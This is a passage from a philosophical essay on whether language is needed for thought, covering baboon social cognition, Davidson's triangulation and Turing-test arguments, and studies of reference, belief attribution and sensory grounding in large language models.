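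Peter Carruthers argues that the parts of a genuine thought need to be able to combine with only some other parts, not all of them. On this weaker requirement, even some insects have concepts, in the sense of mental representations that make up their thoughts. Someone might object that only slow, deliberate human thinking uses real concepts, and that the quick thinking people share with animals uses something less. Carruthers replies that cognitive science gives more reason to treat the shared kind of thinking as genuine and the distinctively human kind as an imitation of it.

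The weaker requirement seems better as a condition for having any thoughts at all. Evans allowed that people only approximate his ideal, and he did not specify how closely a creature must approximate it to think at all. But the stronger constraint may still describe something that people can do and bees can't.

### Who outranks whom

Baboons provide a harder test. Female baboons live in ranked families. According to IOL's *Human society mirrors baboons soap opera*, the highest-ranking female of the top family comes first, then her offspring, then the highest-ranking female of the next family and her offspring, and so on.

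When a dominant female baboon approaches a lower-ranking mother, she usually grunts, and the mother sometimes answers with fear barks. In an early experiment described in *Bioacoustic Field Research*, Dorothy Cheney and colleagues played baboons recordings in which a lower-ranking female seemed to grunt and a higher-ranking female seemed to answer with fear barks. In the comparison trials, they followed the same calls with grunts from a third female, who outranked both of the others and so could have frightened the one that barked. The listeners looked longer when there was no third female. Both recordings contained the same unusual pair of calls, so its strangeness alone does not explain the difference.

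In the next experiment, described in *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons*, Bergman, Beehner and colleagues (2003) played wild female baboons in Botswana recordings that imitated fights between two other females. In some recordings, a female seemed to submit to a lower-ranking relative, and in others to a lower-ranking female from another family. The baboons responded more strongly when the two females came from different families.

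The Penn Gazette's *Who's Who on the Savannah* explains why a rank reversal between families should matter more to the animals than one within a family. When two sisters change places, only ranks within their family are affected, but when two females from different families do, their whole families change places too. In a group of two families with four females each, there are 28 pairs of females. If two sisters next to each other in rank change places, the order changes in one pair, whereas if the two families change places, it changes in 16.

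These baboons seem to show several of the links that the parrot lacked. A female's higher rank conflicts with her submitting to a lower-ranked female, unless a third female could have frightened her. A rank reversal between families also has consequences for females who took no part in the fight. The experiments also bear on the question about the dog. To register that the lower-ranked female has won a fight, a baboon needs to distinguish A dominating B from B dominating A, which involve the same two individuals and the same relation.

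A follower of Brandom can reply that the baboons have expectations, not commitments, and that no baboon asks another for its reasons. That is true, but the lingualist must still explain why expectations this well organised contain no concepts. The better reply is that these expectations may be an island in Hurley's sense, since a baboon may have nothing like the same skill with fruit or trees. *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* notes that most of this work has been on chacma baboons, which have steep hierarchies, and that other baboon species respond differently to social information.

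Robert Seyfarth, who worked on both experiments, compared the baboons' knowledge with language. He told Scientific American that people use hierarchical structures both to organise social relationships and to work out how words are related. In their book *Baboon Metaphysics*, he and Cheney argued that baboons have a language of thought.

Elisabeth Camp doubts that last step in her chapter of the collection that Lurz edited. She objects that people too readily assume a mind must use either pictures or sentences. A family tree is neither, and it could show families by rank from left to right, with the females of each family in order along their own branch. Swapping two names on a branch would then represent a quarrel between sisters, and swapping two branches would represent a change in rank between families. The tree's parts can recombine, and it can represent arrangements that have never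 occurred. The parts of a map can also recombine, since the same marker can go anywhere.

Camp's point weakens both sides' favourite arguments. If a tree is enough, recombining thoughts does not require a public language, and the baboons' abilities are not good evidence for an inner language. But such a tree can represent only a narrow range of things. Sentences can easily express that either A or B outranks C when it is unclear which, or that no female outranks her own mother, but a tree has no obvious way to represent either. So language may extend what a creature can think without being the source of all its concepts, which is close to Glock's position that animals have simple thoughts.

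Sellars himself later accepted, in "Mental Events" (1981), that animals have representational systems, some of them innate, whose states can represent an object as having a certain character. In the simplest systems, which he called Humean, a creature that represents smoke may go on to represent fire because it associates the two. Systems he called Aristotelian also contain something like the words "not", "if" and "all", so a creature can represent the general rule that smoke means fire. Sellars still thought that logic marked an important difference. But if an animal can represent an object as being a certain way, it is hard to maintain that all awareness of kinds depends on language.

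### How could a child begin?

If concepts require language, a child has to learn a first language without having any concepts. Davidson faced this difficulty too, because his holism implied that the various kinds of thought must emerge together. In *The Emergence of Thought* he imagines training a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese". The word would mean nothing to the mouse. He thought that infants first utter words in the same way, and that they would never acquire a language otherwise. But he had no vocabulary for the stages between these first noises and real speech. Describing the child in terms of belief and intention attributes too much to it, and describing only nerves and movements leaves out what needs explaining. He thought this problem might be impossible to overcome.

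Sellars thought the difficulty came partly from a misleading picture. Adults tend to imagine a child learning to talk as someone like themselves in a strange forest on a dark night, dimly aware of things and properties and lacking only the names. In his view, the child has no such awareness, and training builds up habits of saying "green" in front of green things. Later the child learns to treat these remarks as reliable, and can then remember earlier cases as evidence. The earlier remarks did not have to express knowledge when the child made them, so a first piece of knowledge does not require an earlier one.

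Jerry Fodor's objection concerns an earlier stage, when a child is learning a first language. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that to learn the word "red", a child has to form a hypothesis about which things the word applies to and test it against what people say. The correct hypothesis is that "red" applies to red things. A child who could not already represent things as red could not consider that hypothesis, so the child cannot get the concept from the word. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a first language without an inner system of representation at least as expressive as the language. Seyfarth and Cheney quote a similar remark by the linguist Noam Chomsky, that people could not learn a language unless they could already pick out pieces of meaning in the world.

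Sellars would deny that the child forms hypotheses, and training can certainly produce habits without them. Fodor's conclusion is also hard to accept, because it implies that people are born able to represent almost everything they later have words for, including carburettors. Children can presumably build new concepts from simpler ones, or learn them by talking.

But training also depends on how the child already sorts things. An adult who says "red" while holding up a red cup is also holding up something round, shiny and within reach. The child has to connect the word with the colour, and Davidson agreed that this takes an inborn tendency to find some things alike. If the child can also represent the cup as red, in the way Sellars later allowed for animals, it is easier to see how the learning starts. But then a child with no words may expect the juice to be in the red cup, and may be wrong.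 A lingualist could still say that this is not yet a belief because the child cannot give a reason for it, but a two-year-old who has just learned to say "red cup" usually can't give one either.

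## What Davidson's conditions imply for text-trained models

A language model can give several reasons for calling a cup red, although it may have learned everything it says about cups and colours from written text. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson asked what it would take for a computer that answers questions in fluent English to mean anything by its answers.

### What typed answers leave out

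In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Davidson thought the competition was a distraction, since a machine might think and still be easy to distinguish from a person. He imagined a simpler test, in which the interrogator questions one hidden object and decides whether it thinks.

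Suppose the machine's answers are grammatical, fit the questions and show knowledge of the world. Davidson agreed that this could hardly be an accident and that someone's thought must be responsible, but the thought might be the programmer's. A programmer who understood English could have settled how English words connect with things, and then given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would be right to take the answers as meaningful, even though the machine would mean nothing by them.

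Davidson thought Turing's test hides too much of how the machine interacts with its surroundings, though he didn't object to its hiding the machine's internal workings. To find out what the machine means, the interrogator has to see how its words depend on objects and events that both of them can observe, so the machine has to be in view.

A machine may not mean *dog* by "dog" even if a camera and a program make it print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Davidson held that a computer can't mean *dog* by the word if it has never experienced a dog. He supported this with an example based on Hilary Putnam's work. A speaker who has never seen or heard about dogs learns the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs, which Davidson called cogs. If this speaker meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", the speaker is mistaken, because their word applies to cogs. An ordinary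 speaker would say the same thing in the same circumstances, so the difference in meaning must come from the two speakers' histories.

These conditions don't exclude computers as such. Davidson said that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider his friend a person and would change his mind about what a person can be made of. An artefact could think if it was enough like a person to respond to many of the same features of the world and had learned from dealing with them.

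On Davidson's view, language is necessary for thought, but fluent sentences are not sufficient evidence that whatever produced them has language in his sense. Malcolm's dog can't talk about the cats and trees it has lived among, while Davidson's computer produces sentences about them but may never have interacted with any.

Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, applies this criticism to language models and concludes that they do not overcome it. The criticism needs adjusting first, because no programmer decides how a language model's words connect with things. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. If anyone supplied the meanings, it was the people who wrote the text.

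### Background knowledge and interpretation

In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson applied his holism to a computer that stores airline timetables. We can learn from it that a certain flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesday mornings, but the computer doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day. Davidson thought the computer would need a great many other thoughts to have even one.

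That was a fair description of computers in 1990. A current language model can answer questions about flights, Turin, Tuesdays and almost anything related to them, so a shortage of related information is no longer the obstacle. Davidson could reply that more sentences about Turin don't help if the model doesn't mean any of them. In that case, the first premise of his main argument does little by itself to settle whether the model has beliefs, because that depends on whether the model means what it says.

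Davidson also required a speaker to interpret others. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg so that the yolk sets and the white stays runny. The user may have swapped two words by accident, or may have a strange belief about eggs. Chatbots often handle such requests sensibly, for instance by answering the likely question and pointing out the slip. This resembles how Davidson's interpreter assigns a meaning and a belief together. But his interpreter starts without knowing the language and relies on what the speaker says about things they can both see. A text-trained model can't see those things, and it starts with an enormous record of how other people have used the words.

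The model also needs an interpreter. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's radical interpretation, which uses only behaviour, with a version by the American philosopher David Lewis that can also use what researchers find inside a system. Davidson doubted that looking inside would help much. He argued that knowing a device's program, which describes how it handles symbols, doesn't tell us what the symbols are about, or whether they are about anything.

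### Telling a belief from a fact

Since false-belief stories consist of words, language models can take the same tests as schoolchildren. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that such success could be fragile. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often failed to account for changes like this.

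Later models did better, though unevenly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting instead of talking. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them.

These results can't refute Davidson's third premise, which is about creatures without language. They bear on whether models have the concept of belief, but the problem that arose with the apes is worse for models. An ape might follow a rule it learned from watching people, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain each other's mistakes.

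Models did worse on a simpler test. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) studied whether models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether the user holds it. Someone who writes "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" presumably does believe it, so the right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. The published study put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to a summary in Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The newer models, from GPT-4o of May 2024 onward, were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead.

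When the believer was a third person, as in "Mary believes that…", the drop was only 1.6 per cent for the newer models, compared with 15.5 per cent for the older ones. A system with no grasp of belief should do as badly with Mary's beliefs as with the user's. The newer models' failure therefore looks more like trouble applying the concept of belief when the user is wrong than a lack of the concept.

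Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found more evidence for this in ten models with public parameters. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "vaguely remember", models were 50 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true, compared with 28 points for "believe". With "seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. We would expect this if the models were often judging whether the user was right, since someone who doubts a false claim is right. Many of the models' written chains of reasoning also checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, the chains that did so led to the correct answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest.

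Telling the models not to check facts raised their average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for the verbs of positive belief, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can recognise a stated belief but confuse this task with fact-checking.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak evidence that the models have the concept. The right answer is always yes, so a program that only detected that the question repeats the statement would get every answer right. An instruction that made models copy more and reason less would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim suggest asking questions such as "Do I not believe X?", which would help rule out copying, but they did not run that test. They also did not test the leading companies' closed models.

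Some studies of models' inner workings fit the idea of confusion. *Mechanist* (2026) describes separate components for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to others, and attributes failures to interference between competing computations. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model retrieves what a character believes.

Training uses the logarithmic measure of surprise to score a model's predictions of the next token. Davidson would not have counted this as surprise, because adjusting parameters after a bad prediction is not the same as discovering that one had believed something false. He might have been more impressed by a model that disagreed with a user about the cat in the oak, since he thought such a conversation would show a grasp of error. But he assumed that both speakers had the same cat in mind, and he would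 have wanted to know how the model's words came to be about cats.

### Can words inherit their reference?

It is unclear how much history Davidson required. He said that nobody understands a language without many connections between their words and their experiences. But he also said that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must "somehow" trace back causally to samples, and he specified that his cog-speaker had not even heard about dogs, which suggests that hearing about them might have helped. People can certainly think about giant squid after only reading about them. Many of the people who wrote the models' training text had met dogs, so there is a causal route from dogs to a model's use of "dog".

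Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that such a route is enough for a model's words to refer to things. In an example based on theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Giuseppe Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him, and a model gets its words from the same community.

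Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) answer in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that borrowing a word requires an intention. They quote the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to Napoleon. They also argue that a speaker's intentions determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. If it is a cricket bat, what she said is false, even if everyone else thinks she meant the cricket bat.

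The required intentions can be implicit, so a child with no concept of meaning can have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even these. Models process tokens, which are common strings of characters and often not whole words. The string "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about the animal or a baseball bat. The same kind of network could learn from protein data, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. A model also learns only to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict them.

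The point about "bat" holds only where text enters the network. As Leighton explains in *Do LLMs Speak?*, a mechanism called attention then weighs the relevance of the surrounding words, which lets the network capture what a word means in context. The argument from training is not decisive either, since a student who studies only to pass an exam may still learn some chemistry. These replies make the case against implicit intentions in models less clear than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest, though they do not prove that models have such intentions.

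Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If both communities' texts had the same statistical patterns, a model would learn the same parameters from either. They use this to argue that models respond only to statistics and not to whether people could understand the result. But it doesn't follow that the outputs mean nothing. Davidson's cog-speaker is disposed to say exactly what an ordinary speaker says, and both mean something by "dog". On an externalist view, two identical models could likewise mean different things because their words came from different communities.

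Davidson would probably have rejected the title of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper, since his interrogator is right to read the computer's answers as meaningful. He denied only that the computer means anything by them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's comparison with a photocopier fits this distinction, because a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a language model, unlike a photocopier, doesn't preserve anyone's text, so its readers have to supply the meaning, as they might if an ant crawling across sand happened to trace a sentence. But the model doesn't produce its sentences by luck, as the ant does, because they depend on how a great many people have used the words.

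*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes a different source of meaning, the designers' intentions. It rejects Steffen Koch's claim that models inherit reference through training, because training treats people's posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books. But a thermostat displays a truth about the temperature because its designers built it to, and the designers of a language model also meant it to give true answers. This restores a role for Davidson's programmer. The designers' intentions may explain how a sentence on a screen can be true, but they don't show that the model believes it, any more than a thermostat's display shows that it has a belief about the temperature.

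### If it can't mean dog, can it mean anything?

Davidson said that his computer couldn't mean *dog*, and added that there was no reason to think it meant anything at all. In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski (2005) objects to this second claim. Kuczynski argues that a brain in a vat, cut off from the world, could not think about Socrates or water but could still dream. Kuczynski believes it could also have the concept of a leg, because having that concept only requires knowing what legs do. It could be as good at mathematics as anyone. Kuczynski concludes that if Turing's machine can't think, the reason is not its lack of contact with things.

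The example is persuasive partly because we readily assume that a brain like ours is thinking, and nobody is entitled to assume this about a language model. Davidson could also object that knowing what legs do requires concepts of walking, ground and animals, which raise the same problem. Still, Kuczynski is right that lacking some concepts is different from lacking all of them, and Davidson didn't explain how he got from the first to the second.

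Logical words may be the best candidates for words whose meaning doesn't depend on contact with the world. On one view, "and" means what it does because we can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer either one from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill appealed to this kind of view in 2022 to argue that some of what models produce is meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, without expressing the thought that two things are true. They hold that the pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B are propositions, and they deny that a model's sentences express any. This reply adds little for someone unconvinced by their argument about intentions.

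### Reasons without commitments

For inferentialists, the main issue is how a model uses reasons, and a language model does this much better than Brandom's parrot. In Leighton's example, a model that answers that Paris is the capital of France will also accept that Paris is in France and reject the claim that Lyon is the capital. If a user objects, it can defend or change its answer.

Brandom's account also requires a speaker to be bound by what they say. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. Speakers respond to norms when, for example, they adjust to challenges and repair mistakes, and they own norms when they treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to. Leighton thinks language models respond to norms but don't own them, so they take part in linguistic practice without being responsible speakers. Leighton also argues that whether their sentences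 are about the world depends on which theory of meaning one accepts.

Others who draw on Brandom give people the final say. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models produce candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, and people settle what standing those moves have. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that if we treat a chatbot's output as speech, we can't help describing it as asserting and promising, which implies commitments. A shop can honour its chatbot's promise of a refund, but it is less clear who owes a student a justification when a chatbot tells them that a theorem is true.

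Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for commitments in one short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pressed the model to use more moral language, then told it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. Its replies stayed coherent and discussed revising the view, but in Muhammad's judgement they did not clearly retract the earlier claims. One answer from one model is very little evidence, though the method seems good.

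A model's retractions come from training, but that may not be a good reason to dismiss them. Leighton explains that people rated the model's answers, and it learned to produce more of the kind they preferred, including apologies followed by corrections. Parents also train children to apologise, and Sellars thought that children start with trained habits.

A more important difference is that people's commitments carry over from one conversation to the next. If Mary says the bank is open and it is shut, her friends will trust her less, which gives her a reason to be more careful. A chatbot may withdraw a claim for one user and make it again to another a minute later. A system that keeps a record of its past claims could avoid this. An inferentialist then has to say whether keeping track of commitments is enough or whether a speaker must also have something to lose by breaking them.

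### Pots, photographs and files

Triangulation is the condition that a text-only chatbot most obviously fails. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives the example of asking whether a pot is full of water. A person can walk over, look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot can't. For Shanahan, the word "belief" has its original use in situations like this, where people find something out and adjust what they say and do.

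Shanahan says his earlier paper was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", which he considers a matter of degree. Some readers had taken the paper to mean that language models only predict the next word and so cannot have beliefs. A bare model only turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one, and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does behave, so it is natural to speak loosely of what it thinks. The word "belief" needs fewer caveats once the system can take in images, fewer still when it can search the web or run programs, and even fewer when it controls a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

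Davidson was asking what thought is, not only how to use a word, but he too expected thoughtfulness to come in degrees. Many current systems already have the first two of Shanahan's additions, so text-only chatbots are no longer typical.

A model that learned from photographs of dogs has a more direct causal link to dogs than one that has only read about them. Unlike Davidson's machine with a camera, it learned to recognise dogs from examples instead of following a rule someone wrote, which is closer to the kind of history he wanted. If a user shows the model a photograph and it says the animal is a husky, the user can object that it is a wolf.

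The two share both the animal and the image file as causes, so they may not be disagreeing about the animal, though that is the natural way to describe it. Ludwig raised the same problem about two people watching the news. It would help to see whether the model connects the photograph with other evidence about the same animal, such as a second picture from behind or a remark that it is stuffed.

Tools let a model act and observe the results. Suppose a user asks for help with a faulty program. The model edits a file, writes that the program should now work, runs it and gets an error message. It then looks for another cause. The user can open the same file, see the same message and suggest a different explanation. This comes close to Davidson's triangle, with the file in place of his table. So a system might satisfy his conditions for words like "file" and "error" while its use of "dog" still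 depends mostly on what people have written.

Davidson's holism counts against the idea that a model could meet his conditions for a few words at a time. But the concepts of a file and an error are connected to many others, including time, order, cause and what other people want. Children also learn about some parts of the world before others.

Conversation alone contributes less. If the user says the pot is full, the model has no other evidence that it is. A correction can change its answers for the rest of the conversation but usually doesn't change its parameters, although developers may later train on the exchange. Davidson required an artefact to have learned a great deal from its own dealings with the world, and a correction that is lost when the conversation ends falls well short of that.

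Davidson also thought that a machine's history would be hard to discover. We assume that people learned the word "dog" from dogs because that is how people usually learn it, but we would have to be told how a computer learned it, or watch the computer for long enough to find out. Developers of current models can keep records of the text, pictures and tasks used in training, in far more detail than anyone has for a child, so the difficulty is partly one of access. They could use these records to find out what caused a model to use a word as it does, but not whether causes of that kind are enough for thought. Davidson admitted that he did not know exactly what kind of history thought requires.

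## What the case for animal thought implies for text-trained models

If Davidson was wrong and a monkey without language can believe that there is food under the blue box, whether a language model can have beliefs depends on why the monkey can. One explanation is that the monkey sees the box, reaches for it and either gets the food or doesn't, so its inner state is tied to the box itself, and a text-trained model has no such tie. Another is that the state guides the monkey in the right way, by combining with hunger and other information to produce a choice. A model's states might do that too.

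Experiments on animals can't easily show which explanation is right, because in animals the two features occur together. The experimenter had to swap the boxes to find out whether the monkey was following colour or position. Language models may separate the two features as the swap separated colour from position, but no further observation would establish which feature makes something a belief. Stich thought our ordinary idea of belief doesn't settle which of its usual features matters when something has only some of them, and that may be true here as well.

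### Tied to the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the difficulty for computers in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. A program may connect "red" with "scarlet", "ripe" and "colour" by correct rules without connecting any of these words with something red. *Language writ large* (2025) argues that people link words to things by sensing and acting, and that language models completely lack this capacity. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, quoted in Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), hold that the meaning of words must be grounded in perception and action in both people and machines.

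The case for animal thought strengthens this argument. Burge started from accurate and inaccurate perception, Bermúdez from successful action, and Hurley partly from abilities that evolution had shaped. These accounts count against Davidson because they don't require the animal to have language, but they all depend on its interactions with its surroundings. A text-trained model has never seen a plate or lifted a box, and it doesn't go hungry if it is wrong about the food. If such interactions are what make the dog's state a belief about a cat, we can't expect a model without them to have that belief.

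Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, so they argue that it can't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

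The example combines two claims, that the octopus would answer badly and that its answers wouldn't be about catapults. Good enough answers would refute the first claim. The second doesn't depend on how well the octopus answers, so a defender of grounding does better to rely on it.

### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers argues that something can think without ever having had senses. An early version of the idea comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air. The man can't see, and his limbs don't touch, but Avicenna thought he would still affirm his own existence. This man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, an AI system with no senses or mental images that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

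Such a thinker seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes it to be possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. One theory that might rule it out is that all concepts are partly made of sensory representations. This is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Another is that every thought depends on relations to the environment. Hilary Putnam's arguments make this plausible for thoughts about water, but they don't show that thinking that two plus two is four requires such relations.

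A thinker without senses could do much more if it could understand and produce sentences. It could learn to think about Barack Obama by receiving sentences about him. But it would only partly grasp the concept of red, like someone who has learned all about colours in a black-and-white room. Chalmers concludes only that language models' lack of senses doesn't prevent them from thinking, not that they do think.

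The argument is fairly convincing about arithmetic, but someone who argues from animals could accept it there and still resist it for cats, trees and food. These are the things animals most plausibly think about, and the imagined thinker would have the most difficulty with their sensory qualities. On Chalmers's view, a dog might understand what a cat smells like much better than a text-trained model does, but understand what a cause or a number is much less well.

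### Inner states that guide behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from several theories of mental representation. The conditions are that a system's inner states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

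Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program whose only input is the model's internal activity, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the activity carried information about the board.

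A probe might find information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model used the board information, the researchers edited its internal activity to change the state of a square, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They also trained the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It did equally well on those games, which it could not have memorised.

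Othello is an unusually favourable example because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. Nothing about a cat follows from the word "cat" in this way. But ordinary text contains a lot of indirect information about the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found they could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text.

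Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that a representation needs direct contact with what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Cats are causally connected to a model's training text at least as closely.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when a test fails. But users set these agents' goals, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

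The model's not having chosen its goals seems a less serious problem than its instability, because the piping plover didn't choose its goal of protecting its nest either. If a monkey went to the blue box only when the experimenter wore a hat, we would doubt that it believed the box contained food. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, but this would not help if the behaviour were unstable within a single conversation.

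### Colour without sight

Both sides can learn from people who know part of the world mainly through words. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. Across three experiments, they used 54 familiar kinds of object, including natural things (such as lemons), artefacts whose colour affects their use (such as stop signs) and artefacts whose colour doesn't (such as cars). They asked participants what colour each kind usually is and how likely two examples were to be the same colour.

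The blind participants were less likely to know the usual colour of a particular thing, such as a banana. But they reasoned about colour much as the sighted participants did, expecting two natural things of the same kind to match in colour more often than two cars. They also made similar judgements about kinds of object the researchers had invented. Nobody could have told them what colour those were, so they must have understood something about why things have the colours they do. Barratt, who described the research for the British Psychological Society, reports that this understanding almost certainly came from language, though it is unclear at what age people acquire it.

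Other research has found limits to what blind people learn this way. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind people could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

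These results make it hard to argue that people need to see colours to have any concept of them, but they don't show that a system could have such concepts without any perception at all. The blind participants had held lemons and ridden in cars, so they could connect what they heard about colour with objects they already knew, whereas a text-trained model has no prior experience of objects.

### Smelling a flower

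In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings people had given in earlier projects. The words were rated on 18 scales. Seven covered general features, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six covered the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of different parts of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini received instructions matching those given to people.

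For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. Its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. But Xu and colleagues had limited information about how the companies trained the models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

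All four models are now out of date, but using newer ones would not fix a problem with the method. The question of how much one experiences a flower by smelling it is about people, so a model that gets it wrong may know too little about the human sense of smell but still be able to think about flowers.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the gap without giving a model any new senses. After they trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings, the correlation between the model's and people's word similarities rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses reached 0.58 on English words and also improved on the movement scales. Training on questions and answers helped much less, so the model may mainly have learned how to give ratings. Still, if numerical ratings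 can produce most of the human pattern, the pattern is weak evidence of whether a system has senses.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, the models listed four properties or situations associated with each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and moving, feelings and other inner states, social life, and word associations. They compared which nouns drew which kinds of answer from models and from people. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer answers about feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

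The same models did much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these features of a concept when asked directly, but don't draw on them spontaneously as people do.

This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that models lack the concepts. Anyone who thinks that animals have concepts accepts that concepts can be very different from ours. A dog's concept of a cat, if it has one, probably depends more on smell than on sight, and Beck thinks that none of our words matches it exactly.

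*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests a fairer comparison, between text-only models and models that also have some perceptual input. If their representations don't measurably differ, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters. Chalmers cites experiments in which the two kinds of model arranged colours and directions in almost the same way. A defender of grounding can reply that causal history matters even if it makes no difference inside a system. It matters in this way for Davidson's speaker who has met only cogs, but that speaker still has thoughts.

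### When an inner state counts as a belief

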